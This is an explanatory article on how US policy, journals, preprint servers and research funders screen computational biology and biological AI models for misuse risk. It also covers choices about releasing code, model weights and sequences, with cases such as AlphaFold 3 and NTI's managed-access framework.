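# How journals, preprint servers and research funders screen computational biology for misuse risk

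## What is screened, and who sees a study before it is public

Computational biology uses software, and increasingly machine learning, to study genes, proteins, viruses and cells. Most of it carries no security risk, but a small part could help someone cause harm, because a method that helps to design a vaccine may also show how a virus could evade one. Funders, universities, preprint servers (websites that post papers before peer review), conferences and journals all see studies before the public does, and some of them check for this risk. They developed their definitions and procedures for laboratory work on dangerous microbes, and these only partly fit the studies they now also receive in which nobody handles a microbe.

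### Dual-use research, DURC and PEPPs

Dual-use research is meant to be beneficial, but someone could also use its results, materials or tools to cause harm. Almost all of biology fits that description, so the term is little help in deciding what to review. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that a committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink warned of a "dual use dilemma" in biotechnology in 2004. In response, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005, and the board coined the narrower term "dual use research of concern" for the few experiments that raise serious concern.

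Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the subset of dual-use research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture or security on a large scale. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaces the word "directly" with a test. The results must be usable for harm "with no, or only minor, modification", and experts in the field must see a non-trivial likelihood that the research will yield them, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

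The 2024 US policy defines a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) as one resulting from an experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or that weakens the protection people already have from vaccination or past infection. A virus found in nature is not a PEPP, however dangerous it may be.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) removed both terms from federal policy on July 20, 2026. Its central category is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work with a biological agent is DGOF research if it is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as a wider host range or resistance to treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Much of the literature on publication still uses DURC and PEPP.

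### Why lists fit computational work badly

For most of their history, the US rules relied on lists. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules then in force, which required federally funded institutions to assess seven classes of experiment on 15 biological agents. The 2024 policy covered far more agents and nine experimental outcomes, but its main category had the same structure. Officials named the agents and outcomes, and reviewers judged whether work that combined the two was DURC. The advantage of a list is that a researcher can find out quickly, and without much argument, whether a rule might apply.

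A model, however, is not a biological agent, and it has no experimental outcome until somebody uses it. People could use the same model to rank vaccine candidates or to look for variants that escape a vaccine.

Reviewing experiments one at a time is poorly suited to datasets whose risk comes from the accumulation of results. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers mutate a virus thousands of times and record how each change affects immune evasion or binding to human cells. Vaccine designers need such data. Any single measurement may matter little, but the full collection could help someone enhance a pandemic pathogen.

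A designed sequence may have no name to look up because it has never been found in an organism. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports a warning by NIST, the US standards institute, that current sequence screening tools might not detect novel DNA sequences of concern designed with AI.

In a joint statement in *Science* in February 2003, a group of journal editors and authors wrote that some information is too dangerous to publish even though "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". The 2024 US policy on dual-use research dealt with computational work only in voluntary guidance, which encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or of a new agent or toxin.

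The 2026 policy replaces a fixed list of named agents with what officials call a risk-based approach. The serious consequences that reviewers must consider can include an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could itself enable harm. Purely computational research stays outside the prohibition, even when researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on computational results and the work would meet the DGOF definitions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk research clearly from solely computational work. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in computational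 research.

Dropping the old, narrow lists also makes review less predictable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. The new approach can cover risks that nobody thought to list, but two careful reviewers may well disagree about the same proposal.

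### Biological AI models and the parts of a study

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, which biologists write as a string of letters. In one common training method, developers hide some of the letters in millions of these strings, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the missing letters well. In this way, the model learns which combinations of letters tend to occur in nature. Developers can then train it further on laboratory measurements to predict a particular property of a protein from its sequence.

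*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes three main uses of AI in biology: predicting the properties of molecules, evaluating mutations, and generating new proteins, genes or longer stretches of genome. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to predict which variants would thrive and which would escape immunity.

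A model's training data largely determine what it can do. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data.

The example study is an invented case of what a reviewer may have to look at. A university group wants to help vaccine designers keep up with a changing virus, so it builds a model that predicts how changes in a viral surface protein affect antibody binding. The group works only on computers, using existing measurements from other laboratories, and wants to publish a paper, code, model weights and data.

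In the paper's text and figures, the authors explain their method and report how well the predictions matched measurements. The code contains the instructions for preparing the data, training the model and running it. A reader who has only the code must still find suitable data and pay for computing before the model does anything useful.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, remove that obstacle. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, including for purposes the authors did not intend. The training data in the example study are protein sequences and a large table of measurements, each recording how strongly antibodies bound an altered protein. Others could use the table to train a different and perhaps better model.

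The authors' list leaves out the output sequences, the protein variants that the model proposes or ranks. The authors intend to print only a handful in the paper. Anyone with the weights could generate the rest, so any decision about the weights in effect covers the outputs too.

These parts are often published in different places. Researchers typically put code on GitHub, Zenodo or the Open Science Framework, as Smith and Sandbrink note, or in files attached to the article, and many fields have their own data repositories. An editor who reads only the manuscript may not see the files that matter most for misuse. Instead of releasing everything, authors can remove details or control access.

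### Who can check a study, and when

Someone could examine a study for misuse risk at up to six points. The table lists them in their usual order, with US federal rules for the first two.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | Time available | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding proposal | The funder; for potential DGOF research, a federal review body makes a recommendation | 90 days for the federal body, where practicable | Refuse the money or attach conditions |
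| Institution | A designated official and a review committee of at least five members | Before the proposal goes in, then at least once a year for funded projects that the federal body reviewed | Withhold certification, set and supervise a plan to reduce risk |
| Preprint server | Staff or volunteer screeners | Usually days | Decline to post |
| Conference | Program chairs, advised by reviewers | A fixed calendar, usually of a few months | Reject the paper or ask for changes |
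| Journal | Editors, advised by reviewers and sometimes by outside experts | Weeks to months, with no common limit | Ask for changes, delay or refuse |
| Code or model repository | Usually nobody before upload; the host's staff afterwards | No set period | Remove files or restrict access |

The first two checkpoints come early enough to change the research itself. If the example study is submitted for a federal grant, its lead researcher must state in writing whether the work is DGOF research or could become so. Bioinformatics counts as life sciences research under the 2026 policy, so this requirement applies even to work done only on computers. The answer would probably be no, and the independent federal body would then have no reason to examine the model in detail. Beyond this point, funders' rules differ considerably.

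Parts of this system are not yet in place. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, states in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that potential DGOF research remains paused until NIH has set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School, in a list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, advises institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance.

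A study passes no checkpoint during the long period between the institution's review and the first public version. In that time, researchers give talks, teach, consult colleagues and circulate drafts. Fink's committee pointed out in 2004 that substantial information may have spread in these ways before a manuscript reaches a journal, so it wanted review to begin at the earliest stages. It also wanted a check at publication, which spreads results most widely.

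Preprints make research public earlier. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some form of screening before posting. Screeners have little time, and an author they turn away can try another server. Their decision still matters a great deal because, as Musunuri and colleagues stress, nobody can take back dangerous information once a public server has released it.

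Machine learning researchers often publish at conferences rather than in journals. A conference must decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date, and its reviewers may know much more about model design than about virology. Journals can more easily delay a decision and consult specialists, but Musunuri and colleagues report that only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risk.

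Authors normally upload files to a repository themselves. Smith and Sandbrink proposed that repositories require authors to declare, using a list of criteria, that a submission has no dual-use potential. Repositories would reject submissions with such potential unless the authors had taken steps to reduce the risk. This would depend on authors recognizing a risk in their own work.

The order in the table is also not fixed. Authors may post a preprint on the day they submit to a journal, and put the code and weights online with it. If the example study is released this way, its weights will have been public for months before a journal editor could ask to keep them private. People disagree about whether review at publication can still catch much under these conditions.

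### Mostly voluntary rules

Journals and private funders follow their own rules and mostly have no legal duty to look for misuse risk. Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote in 2005 that US officials can advise a journal but cannot order it to withhold a paper merely because they find the results sensitive. The government's way to restrict such research is to classify it, under a Reagan-era presidential directive that otherwise favors open release.

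A computational paper tested this in the same year. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted a mathematical model of an attack on the food supply, and reporters already had the proof under embargo. A senior health official then wrote to object. The journal delayed publication, and its representatives met with government officials. The Academy's council then decided to publish the article as originally accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

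The 2026 policy leaves this arrangement in place. Journals "should consider" review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual for such manuscripts. If a journal advises authors to identify such research in their cover letters, however, they must describe the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review.

The policy leaves a larger gap in privately funded research. The U.S. government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all DGOF research, regardless of who funds it, would require further legislation. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including privately funded projects. An institution or company without such funds is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, although failing to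 do so may count against it if it later seeks federal money. Some laws apply regardless of funding, notably export controls and the regulations on possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but neither imposes a general duty to review manuscripts for misuse.

Which research must be reviewed varies by country. In Canada, according to Musunuri and colleagues, every institution that works with pathogens and toxins must assess the dual-use risks of its research, whoever funds it. Such requirements were rare when they wrote in 2021. They cite an international index that found adequate review of research with especially dangerous pathogens in only 1% of countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a framework for governing dual-use research that governments can adapt to their own needs.

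## How funders screen proposals for misuse risk

Where US federal rules don't apply, each funder decides whether to ask about misuse before it pays for a study. Several British funders have asked since the mid-2000s. Their applicants declare any risk, reviewers comment on it, and a committee decides whether to fund the work and on what conditions. The researchers must report new risks during the project.

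### The joint approach of 2005

In September 2005, the Wellcome Trust, a charity, and two public bodies, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), published a joint policy on research misuse. Together they spent roughly £1.2 billion a year. *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* (Carr, 2006), a Wellcome presentation, lists new British legislation and the Fink committee's report among the influences on the policy. The funders also consulted 32 members of their own committees, who supported specific guidance and some changes in procedure.

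Under the 2005 policy, the funders added a question about misuse to their application forms, told referees to consider misuse, gave funding committees a process for handling concerns, and added misuse to their guidelines on good research practice. A later version of the statement, BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Managing risks of research misuse*, also requires researchers to notify the funders and other relevant authorities if a risk changes or a new one emerges during the project.

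The funders wrote that the changes would not stop someone who mainly intended harm, "nor will they identify new risks that arise as the research progresses". They expected universities to do most to address those problems, through local oversight, training and careful appointments. They also held that responsible research must not be unduly restricted, even when it involves dangerous agents, and they preferred a system run largely by scientists themselves. The procedure was meant to make people think about misuse early, and only occasionally to stop a project.

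The five steps are not limited to laboratory work, but an applicant who thought of misuse mainly in terms of dangerous microbes would have found little in them to help judge a model.

### The two policies that replaced it

The partners have since taken separate approaches. BBSRC and MRC are now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that unites the UK's seven research councils. In UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, the two councils explain that they revised their statement because engineering biology, AI, machine learning and the threats had changed so much. The current version, UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, applies across UKRI and was last updated on June 2, 2026.

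Wellcome now has its own *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*. The policy is undated, but it existed by September 30, 2025, when Wellcome updated its *Responsible conduct of research* guidelines with a note that the material on synthetic DNA and RNA had moved to the new policy. It probably appeared earlier that year, since *Managing risks of research misuse policy*, a page by BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust on UKRI's website, still presented the joint statement as current in March 2025. This is weak evidence, because funders can be slow to update their pages. Wellcome's own index of policies still described the joint statement in July 2026.

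Both policies cover mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use.

| | Wellcome | UKRI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All research it funds; definitions refer to harm to people and animals | All biological and biomedical research it funds, in any country; examples include plant pathogens |
| AI and computational work | Any that could pose biosafety, biosecurity or misuse risks | Specific examples, including AI in pathogen research and unrestricted access to predictive tools |
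| Mirror life | Study or development of mirror molecules | Work toward mirror organisms |
| Independent expert advice | Researchers must seek it | UKRI encourages researchers to seek it, and can seek its own |
| Conditions on a particular award | The policy mentions none; general grant conditions apply | UKRI can add them, including a right to follow up during the project |
| Costs | Training, related travel, and staff to manage biological risks where the institution has none | The statement mentions only public engagement |

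UKRI gives applicants and reviewers examples to help them recognize risky computational projects, including the computational redesign of genetic features linked to disease, experiments that an AI system designs without human intervention, and the sharing of data on sequences of concern. Wellcome instead leaves applicants to work out for themselves whether their use of AI "could pose risks".

Wellcome is stricter about expert advice. Every researcher it funds must have someone independent, such as a local biosafety committee, review the plan for managing risks. These committees are used to judging containment and laboratory practice, but they may have no member who can assess a machine learning model. Wellcome also accepts independent reviewers, who would suit a computational group better.

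Wellcome's definitions no longer include plants, which is a smaller difference and possibly an oversight. The old joint statement used the US definition of DURC, which covers crops.

### From declaration to final report

Screening begins with a declaration by the applicant. UKRI requires applicants to identify any potential for misuse or accidental harm, and promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions". Applicants know their project best, but they also have the most to lose from reporting a problem. UKRI said it would add a question to its application form from early 2026. Applicants and reviewers are to consider the tools used in the research, all its intended outputs and "scenarios beyond intended applications". The last of these matters most for biological AI models, which may be open to misuse even if their intended purpose is harmless.

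Wellcome asks applicants to highlight the risks in their application form. They must also explain how they have considered lower-risk methods or locations, and justify a higher-risk approach if the science needs one. Before the work starts, they must carry out a project-specific risk assessment.

Reviewers can then notice what the applicant missed or played down. UKRI tells them to consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicant has dealt adequately with alternatives, risks and ethics. Reviewers must raise any concerns in their reviews or when recommending funding. But a reviewer who knows machine learning well may see nothing unusual in a plan to release model weights, since this is common in the field. Wellcome sets out duties for researchers and their institutions in its policy, but does not describe there how its own reviewers and committees assess misuse risk.

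If a reviewer or panel member raises a concern, UKRI tries to resolve it before making the award. It can consult more experts, require a formal risk assessment, ask the institution for assurances, or make funding depend on approval by a local safety committee. Its funding committees can also recommend a proposal with conditions. UKRI does not list refusal among these options. It says it will fund research that has appropriate safeguards and responsible oversight, and it warns against unduly impeding higher-risk work, for example when a biological threat is already present.

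Funders can enforce these promises through conditions of award. UKRI can write specific requirements into a grant and check on them during the project. Wellcome relies on the general terms in its *Grant conditions*, which require grantholders to comply with all its funding policies. It warns that it may audit institutions and impose sanctions if they fail to do so.

Both funders also require researchers to report new risks during the work. This may be the most useful step for computational projects, because nobody knows at the proposal stage how well a model will perform. Wellcome asks researchers to report significant changes in the level of risk, unexpected high-risk traits in an organism, and incidents or near misses. A computational group would normally have only the first to report. UKRI asks for reports of any significant change, including an increase in the level or scale of a misuse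 risk. Neither funder explains which improvements in a model would count as significant. The duty also applies to the funded project, while other people can keep adapting a released model for years.

### Computational work as a safeguard and as a risk

Wellcome's policy lists in silico models (computer simulations or predictions) among lower-risk methods, alongside weakened viruses and harmless stand-ins for them. It also lists computational and AI research among the kinds of work that could pose a risk.

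These two positions are compatible if they refer to different risks. Replacing an experiment on a live virus with a computer model removes the danger of an accident, because a model cannot infect anyone, but someone could still misuse the results. Using a model may increase that risk, because a file is easier to copy than a strain in a locked freezer.

Wellcome's policy does not draw this distinction, so an applicant could easily conclude that avoiding laboratory work is enough to address a project's risks. That would be roughly right for many projects, since comparing known viruses on a computer is safer than making a new one, but it is a poor guide when a project's main product is a tool that other people can run.

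The same gap appears in *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, developed with outside experts to help funders review proposals. Under the guidance, a funder first screens shortlisted proposals quickly, then examines the risks and benefits of those that raise concern. Finally, it decides what the researchers must do to reduce the risks and checks whether they have a plan for handling sensitive information before publication. For the second step, NTI suggests computer comparisons of existing viruses as a possible substitute for experiments that enhance a virus.

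But the first question in the process is whether the research is entirely in silico. If it is, the funder stops there and uses whatever other guidelines it has, because NTI is still developing instructions for such work. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, and promises a separate framework for it. A funder that relied on this guidance alone would therefore have no method for reviewing research like the example study.

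### Open research and restricted tools

UKRI's examples of misuse risk include "unrestricted access" to predictive and computational technologies, where that access may enable risky research. UKRI also expects the researchers it funds to share their findings openly and promptly. A group that wants to publish a model may find it hard to meet this expectation while avoiding the risk of misuse.

The statement's wording suggests that security takes priority over openness. Researchers must first consider whether sharing materials, data or know-how could help someone cause harm or threaten national security. "Beyond these considerations", they should follow UKRI's open research policies. On this reading, a group could withhold its model weights for a good security reason without breaking the rules on openness.

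UKRI does not say how strong the reason for limiting sharing must be or who judges it. Almost any competent protein model could count, taken literally, as a technology that "may enable" research with misuse risk. UKRI presumably does not want researchers to withhold all such models, but it gives no threshold. It does not mention managed access, which would let checked users work with a model without making it public. It also reserves the right to require faster sharing in a public health emergency, when a model of a changing virus would be most valuable to vaccine designers.

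Wellcome also has reasons to favor openness. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Wellcome and Biohub, a research organization, provided $20 million to start a fund for open-source scientific software. This is compatible with screening for misuse, since most scientific software poses no security problem. But researchers who hear mostly about the benefits of sharing may not think to ask whether their own model is an exception.

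### The example study under both policies

If the group behind the example study applies to Wellcome, it should highlight a misuse risk, because its model could also help someone look for variants that escape antibodies. The group could easily answer the question about lower-risk methods, because it already works only on computers.

The group must then get independent advice. A useful adviser would need to understand both viral immunity and what someone outside the group could do with the model's weights. The university must show that it has considered how to ensure responsible use of AI tools that pose biological risks. Wellcome would pay for biosecurity training. It would also pay for part of a staff member's time if the university had nobody suitable. Its list of the costs it covers does not include an outside evaluation of the model or a system for controlling access to it.

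At UKRI, the study would match one of the published examples of misuse risk, the use of AI in pathogen research. If the group plans to put the weights online, it would also match a second, unrestricted access to a predictive tool. The group would declare these risks and describe its safeguards. A reviewer might ask why the weights need to be public. UKRI could then require a risk assessment before the work begins, or add a condition that the group report on its release plans.

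Both funders would probably support the project, because it has an obvious benefit and neither policy makes misuse risk grounds for automatic refusal. The hardest decision, whether to release the weights, could easily be left to the researchers. Wellcome's policy includes no specific question about it, and at UKRI much would depend on whether a reviewer raised it.

Two years later, the group might find that its model also makes good predictions for a related virus that was not in the training data. Under either policy, the group should consider whether this changes the risk enough to tell the funder. Nobody else is likely to know about the result at that stage.

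### What other funders of biological AI require

The most detailed public procedure for AI tools comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine development. CEPI (2026) issued a form in February for projects that develop such tools, including biological AI models, language models and AI agents. Applicants score their own tool on several questions:

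- how much it would help an expert to cause harm, compared with existing tools
- how far it would lower the barriers for a non-expert
- how independently it operates
- how its benefits compare with its risks

Applicants also describe their safeguards, such as filtering the training data or having outsiders test the tool. If they plan to make the tool fully open source, they must justify that choice. The group in the example study would therefore have to justify releasing its weights before it received any money.

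CEPI's biosecurity staff and a scientific team then review the form. They can ask for more information, reject the proposal, refer it for further evaluation within CEPI, agree to it in principle with extra oversight, or accept it. CEPI may require managed access or an evaluation by outside experts, and it can pay for measures that reduce risk. In the form, applicants also commit to telling CEPI as soon as reasonably possible if the risks change.

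The scores are less precise than they look. Applicants assign them, and the form sets no limit above which CEPI will refuse a project. In the final tally, a project gets five points if it involves laboratory work and one if it is purely computational, so the assumption that computational work is safer is also built into this procedure. CEPI acknowledges that there are no established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools, and it is working with the research organization RAND to identify ways people could misuse its own AI platform. The rules are also new, and according to Shallcross and Hebbeler, in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, CEPI is applying its wider biosecurity policy to new grantees first.

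The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has taken almost the opposite approach to openness. In 2025 it offered US academics time on a cluster of 1,024 advanced chips to train large biological models. *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI* (2025) required successful applicants to commit to sharing their code and weights, and to post a preprint no later than their first submission to a journal. The published application instructions contained no question about misuse, and the selection criteria did not mention it. The funder could grant exceptions to its sharing rules in rare cases, and it had to approve all releases for compliance with the law and its guidelines on responsible AI, but by then the researchers would already have trained the model.

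The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biologists in the United States, says it supports "people, not projects", so it has less occasion to examine each project in advance. HHMI's *Research Policies* lists no policy on dual-use research. Investigators at universities must follow their host institution's rules. HHMI wants its scientists to be free to publish promptly and to share tools and data.

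Neither the Gates Foundation nor Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, appears to have published a policy on misuse risk. Since January 2025, the Gates Foundation's *2025 Open Access Policy Grantee Guide* (2025) has required all grantees to post their manuscripts as preprints under a license that lets others reuse the work. This makes the preprint server's screening more important.

Coefficient Giving is unusual because it spends heavily on preventing biological catastrophes, and it expected to give more than $100 million for that purpose in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited work on topics including safeguards for AI models, but did not ask applicants to declare misuse risks in their own projects. The first application was limited to 500 words. Staff planned to investigate selected projects for one or two months before making a grant, and may well ask about misuse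 then. Some of the invited research, such as tests of whether AI models could assist experts with dangerous pathogens, would clearly produce results that need careful handling.

NTI and CEPI have tried to establish a common standard. Funders that sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review proposals for biosecurity before funding them and to check compliance afterwards. The suggested measures explicitly cover in silico research that could become harmful when someone turns a digital design into a physical organism or material. But NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* listed only three signatories in August 2026: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. Gates, HHMI, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were not listed. Wellcome was not listed either, although it has a policy on misuse risk. NTI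 believes that most funders do no rigorous biosecurity review, but it gives no figures.

### How often funders flag or refuse a proposal

Very few figures exist on how many proposals funders flag, and those are old. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that Wellcome had identified three proposals for extra security scrutiny by the end of 2006. It decided that, on balance, none of them posed a concern. Between 2009 and early 2014, staff flagged two more applications to the funding committee. Wellcome rejected both on scientific merit, not for security reasons.

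That makes five known cases and no known refusal because of misuse risk. Rappert does not give the number of applications Wellcome received, so nobody can calculate a rate from these figures. The figures also leave out 2007 and 2008, and they are weak evidence about biological AI models, most of which researchers developed later.

The low numbers may mean that dangerous proposals are rare. They could also mean that applicants and reviewers fail to recognize them. Rappert notes that many scientific bodies considered researchers largely unaware of how others might misuse their work. The numbers also don't capture some effects of screening, such as when a researcher drops a risky experiment before applying or adds a safeguard because the form has a question about misuse.

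Newer data would help distinguish between these explanations. Neither Wellcome nor UKRI commits in its policy to publishing how many proposals it flags, changes or refuses. NTI suggests that signatories of the compact could share records of research they decided not to fund, but only with other funders.

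## Deciding what to release: code, model weights, sequences and data

Funders mostly leave researchers to decide what to publish. A group has five options for each part of its study and can choose differently for each one. For example, it can publish its method in full and keep the model weights private.

| Option | Main advantage | Cost to reproducibility | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can check the work and build on it | None | Nobody can recall the copies |
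| Delayed release | Others get time to prepare a defense or treatment | Readers cannot check the result in the meantime | The defense is late, or someone else publishes first |
| Partial release | Readers can judge the method while the riskiest part stays private | Depends on what is missing | Others reconstruct the missing part |
| Managed access | Researchers with a good reason can still use the material | Checking takes longer, and some people are shut out | A user passes on a copy, or the host runs out of money |
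| No release | Fewest people can misuse the material | Readers must trust the authors | Someone leaks or rebuilds it, or journals refuse the paper |

A group can widen restricted access later, but it cannot restrict what it has already made public. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) warn that once a model's code, data and weights are all public, some version will probably always be available. Users can also remove any safeguards the developers built in. These are good reasons to restrict access at first when the risk is unclear, although a temporary restriction can easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

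Releasing one part can also undo a decision to withhold another. Carter and Butchello think code alone may be enough for a journal to judge what is new about a model. But a skilled person with both the code and the training data can produce an equivalent model, given enough computing power. Keeping the weights private therefore achieves little if the code and data are public and training is cheap, though it achieves more if training is very expensive. If the data are private, the developers can control access to the data instead of the weights.

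Authors can let others check a result without giving everyone the files. Smith and Sandbrink suggest giving peer reviewers access while they assess the paper, then setting separate conditions for everyone else. Authors can publish simulated data, or remove the worrying parts of a real dataset. They can also run other people's analysis code on data that those people never see. If they publish a checksum, a short string calculated from a file, anyone who gets the file later can confirm that it hasn't been altered. A checksum does not show whether the results are right.

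Repositories' rules limit these choices. Harvard Dataverse and the Open Science Framework let depositors restrict access to files. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, can require users to register and accept a license. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept an access agreement, but Smith and Sandbrink found nothing in the agreement about the purpose of the research. GenBank, the main US sequence database, lets submitters hold back a sequence until they publish. After that anyone can download it, so an author who wants to share a sequence only with checked users has to put it somewhere else.

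### AlphaFold 3 and *Nature*'s rules on code

Most journals want authors to share whatever readers need to check a paper. *Nature* requires authors to make data and code available promptly and "without undue qualifications", according to a passage quoted in the student-run GGR Newsletter. In May 2024, however, it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code. AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to.

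Readers of the AlphaFold 3 paper got a website that allowed ten predictions a day, and pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in a form that a computer cannot run. Roland Dunbrack, one of the peer reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He, Wankowicz, Beltrao and seven others protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that the website could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that researchers might still be unable to tell whether it matched the original.

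In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, described a policy of making code available "upon reasonable request", with exceptions. The journal weighs many factors, including biosecurity. When authors do not share code, the journal works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode.

Biosecurity probably did not decide this case. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published when the paper came out, reported that Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts while developing the AlphaFold models. The company concluded that AlphaFold 3 could be safely released and did not materially increase risk compared with similar tools. That assessment accompanied the launch of the website, so it doesn't show that the company considered public weights equally safe.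 But Google DeepMind also had a commercial reason to keep the model to itself, and *Nature* did not say how much biosecurity influenced its decision. A critic in Undark argued that the journal should hold everyone to the same standard, and that the paper should have stayed on a preprint server until the authors could share what others needed to reproduce it.

Google DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 3 for academic use on November 11, 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024), its partner on the model. Anyone can download the code, but researchers must request the weights through a form, and Google DeepMind grants access at its sole discretion, according to its *AlphaFold 3* page on GitHub. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that only non-commercial organizations, such as universities and government bodies, may use the weights.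 This is a form of managed access, although a ban on commercial use does little to improve biosecurity.

Other researchers have since built an open counterpart, described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Withholding AlphaFold 3 therefore delayed wider use of this kind of model but did not prevent it. The dispute would also have been easier to judge if the authors had explained in the paper why they withheld the code.

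### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, from an infant with botulism. Journals normally expect authors to put a new gene sequence in a public database, but the scientists withheld this one because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against the toxin. They had consulted several US government agencies, and the editors agreed to publish the papers and leave out the sequence until a treatment was available.

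Federal scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralize the toxin, which was a hybrid of known types. The sequence is now public. Withholding it was reasonable given what the authors believed at the time, but secrecy may have delayed the correction because few outsiders could study the toxin.

This is a useful precedent for withholding a single sequence, because the authors could say what they were withholding, why, and what event would allow its release. Model weights are harder to handle this way because a model can produce a huge number of sequences, and no single treatment would remove the risk from all of them. Authors who withhold weights could instead set a date for reviewing the decision.

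Delay also works best when someone uses the time to fix the problem. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a protein-design study that exposed weaknesses in DNA screening. The researchers waited until protections were in widespread use, then offered the sensitive material through tiered access.

### NTI's managed access framework

Carter and Butchello published their framework in January 2026, after interviews with developers, funders and other experts. They match access to a tool's risk level and to what the user receives. A user may get the full model, or may only send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the host's computers.

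| Risk level | Example | Who can get the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a gene therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
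| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Checks on users become stricter as the risk rises. To identify a legitimate user, the host confirms contact details and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the host verifies their identity more thoroughly and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the host checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague.

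Developers and the platforms that host their models would apply the framework voluntarily. They would also assign the risk levels, which is probably the framework's weakest point. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. But there is no established method for combining these factors, so two groups could easily give similar models different ratings. Carter and Butchello also acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment.

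After releasing a model through an API, the host can still watch for unusual patterns of use, limit the number of requests or refuse some of them. An API can also make the model available to more people, since users do not need their own powerful computers or much programming skill. However, it is less useful for reproducibility than releasing the weights, because most APIs do not let users inspect them.

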